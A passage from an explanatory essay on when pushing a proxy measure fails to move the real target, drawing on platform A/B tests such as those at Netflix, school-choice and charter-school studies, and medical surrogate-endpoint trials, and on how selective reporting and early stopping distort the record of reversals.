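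A platform can raise short-run activity by showing people things they value or by showing them clickbait, and the two have different long-run effects. Reversals are rare overall partly because most experiments don't change the mix of the two much. The average reversal rate across all experiments would therefore be a poor guide for someone about to test a change that shifts the mix a lot.

Companies also use past experiments to design better proxies. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) combines several short-term measures into a sum, weighted using a company's earlier experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past experiments at Netflix to compare launch rules based on an old and a new proxy. Netflix adopted the new proxy and has since calculated it for 257 experiments.

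A proxy chosen this way has been shown to work only for the kinds of change in the record. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a relation found in experiments with notifications may mislead in experiments with rankings. They also describe a hypothetical team that finds that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. The proxy would rise, but for a reason absent from the earlier experiments.

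### School programmes

Education has smaller collections, and the proxy is usually a test score. In *Do Impacts on Test Scores Even Matter?* (2018), Hitt, McShane and Wolf compared effects on scores with effects on later attainment, such as finishing high school or entering college, across more than 20 US school-choice programmes. They found only a weak relation between the two kinds of effect.

Noise could explain some of that weakness. Suppose a programme improves both scores and graduation, and a study has an even chance of detecting each effect. If the errors are independent, half of such studies will find a significant effect on only one outcome, even though the programme improves both.

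In *Charter Schools and Labor Market Outcomes*, Dobbie and Fryer studied individual charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) in Texas. Schools that lowered test scores also tended to lower their students' later earnings, but schools that raised scores had no discernible effect on earnings. Fitting a single straight line to all the schools would hide this difference. A school's effect on high school graduation, however, predicted its effect on earnings among both weak and strong schools.

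The Texas rating system led to gains at one threshold and losses at the other, which would be only two points on a plot like this. Nobody seems to have collected enough rating systems to tell how typical it is.

### Which pushes enter the record

People remember reversals because they are surprising. In the best-known surrogate paradox, doctors expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to save lives, because irregular heartbeats are associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials found that the drugs increased those deaths. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pushes reverse, and that people write about half of the reversals but only 1% of the other 980 pushes. Readers would then find about ten reversals and ten ordinary results, and might conclude that half of all pushes reverse, although only 2% do.

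After a push fails, people also tend not to try a second one. After the torcetrapib trial, nobody was going to test a higher dose. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually end experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so long experiments mostly involve modest effects. Experiments on obviously harmful changes end soonest, which leaves less evidence on whether a bad short-run result predicts a bad long-run one.

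This habit can also create false reversals. Suppose a change has no effect, and teams repeat it only if the first estimate was positive. Half of the repeats will give a negative estimate, so the record will contain many cases of a positive estimate followed by a negative one. It will contain no cases of the opposite order, because nobody repeated a change that had seemed to fail. If researchers had stopped trying to lower cholesterol after clofibrate failed, doctors would not know that statins succeed.

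### Few collections of further pushes

Most of these collections compare different ways of pushing a proxy. In pooled medical trials, each data point is usually a different drug or combination of drugs, and at Netflix each was a different change to an algorithm. The glaucoma and schizophrenia analyses instead compare the same treatments across clinics.

These collections contain almost no further pushes of the same intervention. The points on the right-hand side of a plot belong to other interventions, so they don't show what happens when somebody pushes the proxy harder with the same one. In the example with six interventions, F raised the proxy by 7 and the target by 4. We can't infer from this what would happen to the target if somebody doubled the strength of C and raised its effect on the proxy from 3 to 6. C might have a side route whose effect grows with the dose, or the mixture of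 interventions might hide a curved response.

Some long online experiments contain a series of pushes, because engineers keep updating the product that the treated group sees. Sigerson and colleagues point out that such an experiment measures the effect of the whole sequence, and they list separating the effects of individual updates as an unsolved problem.

To cover further pushes, a collection would need many studies like the Canadian erythropoietin trial, which had a placebo group and two targets. An analyst could calculate two effect ratios per study, one for the step from placebo to the lower target and one for the step from the lower target to the higher, and count how often the two had opposite signs. Drug developers routinely compare several doses, but usually in early trials that are too small and too short to measure effects on deaths.
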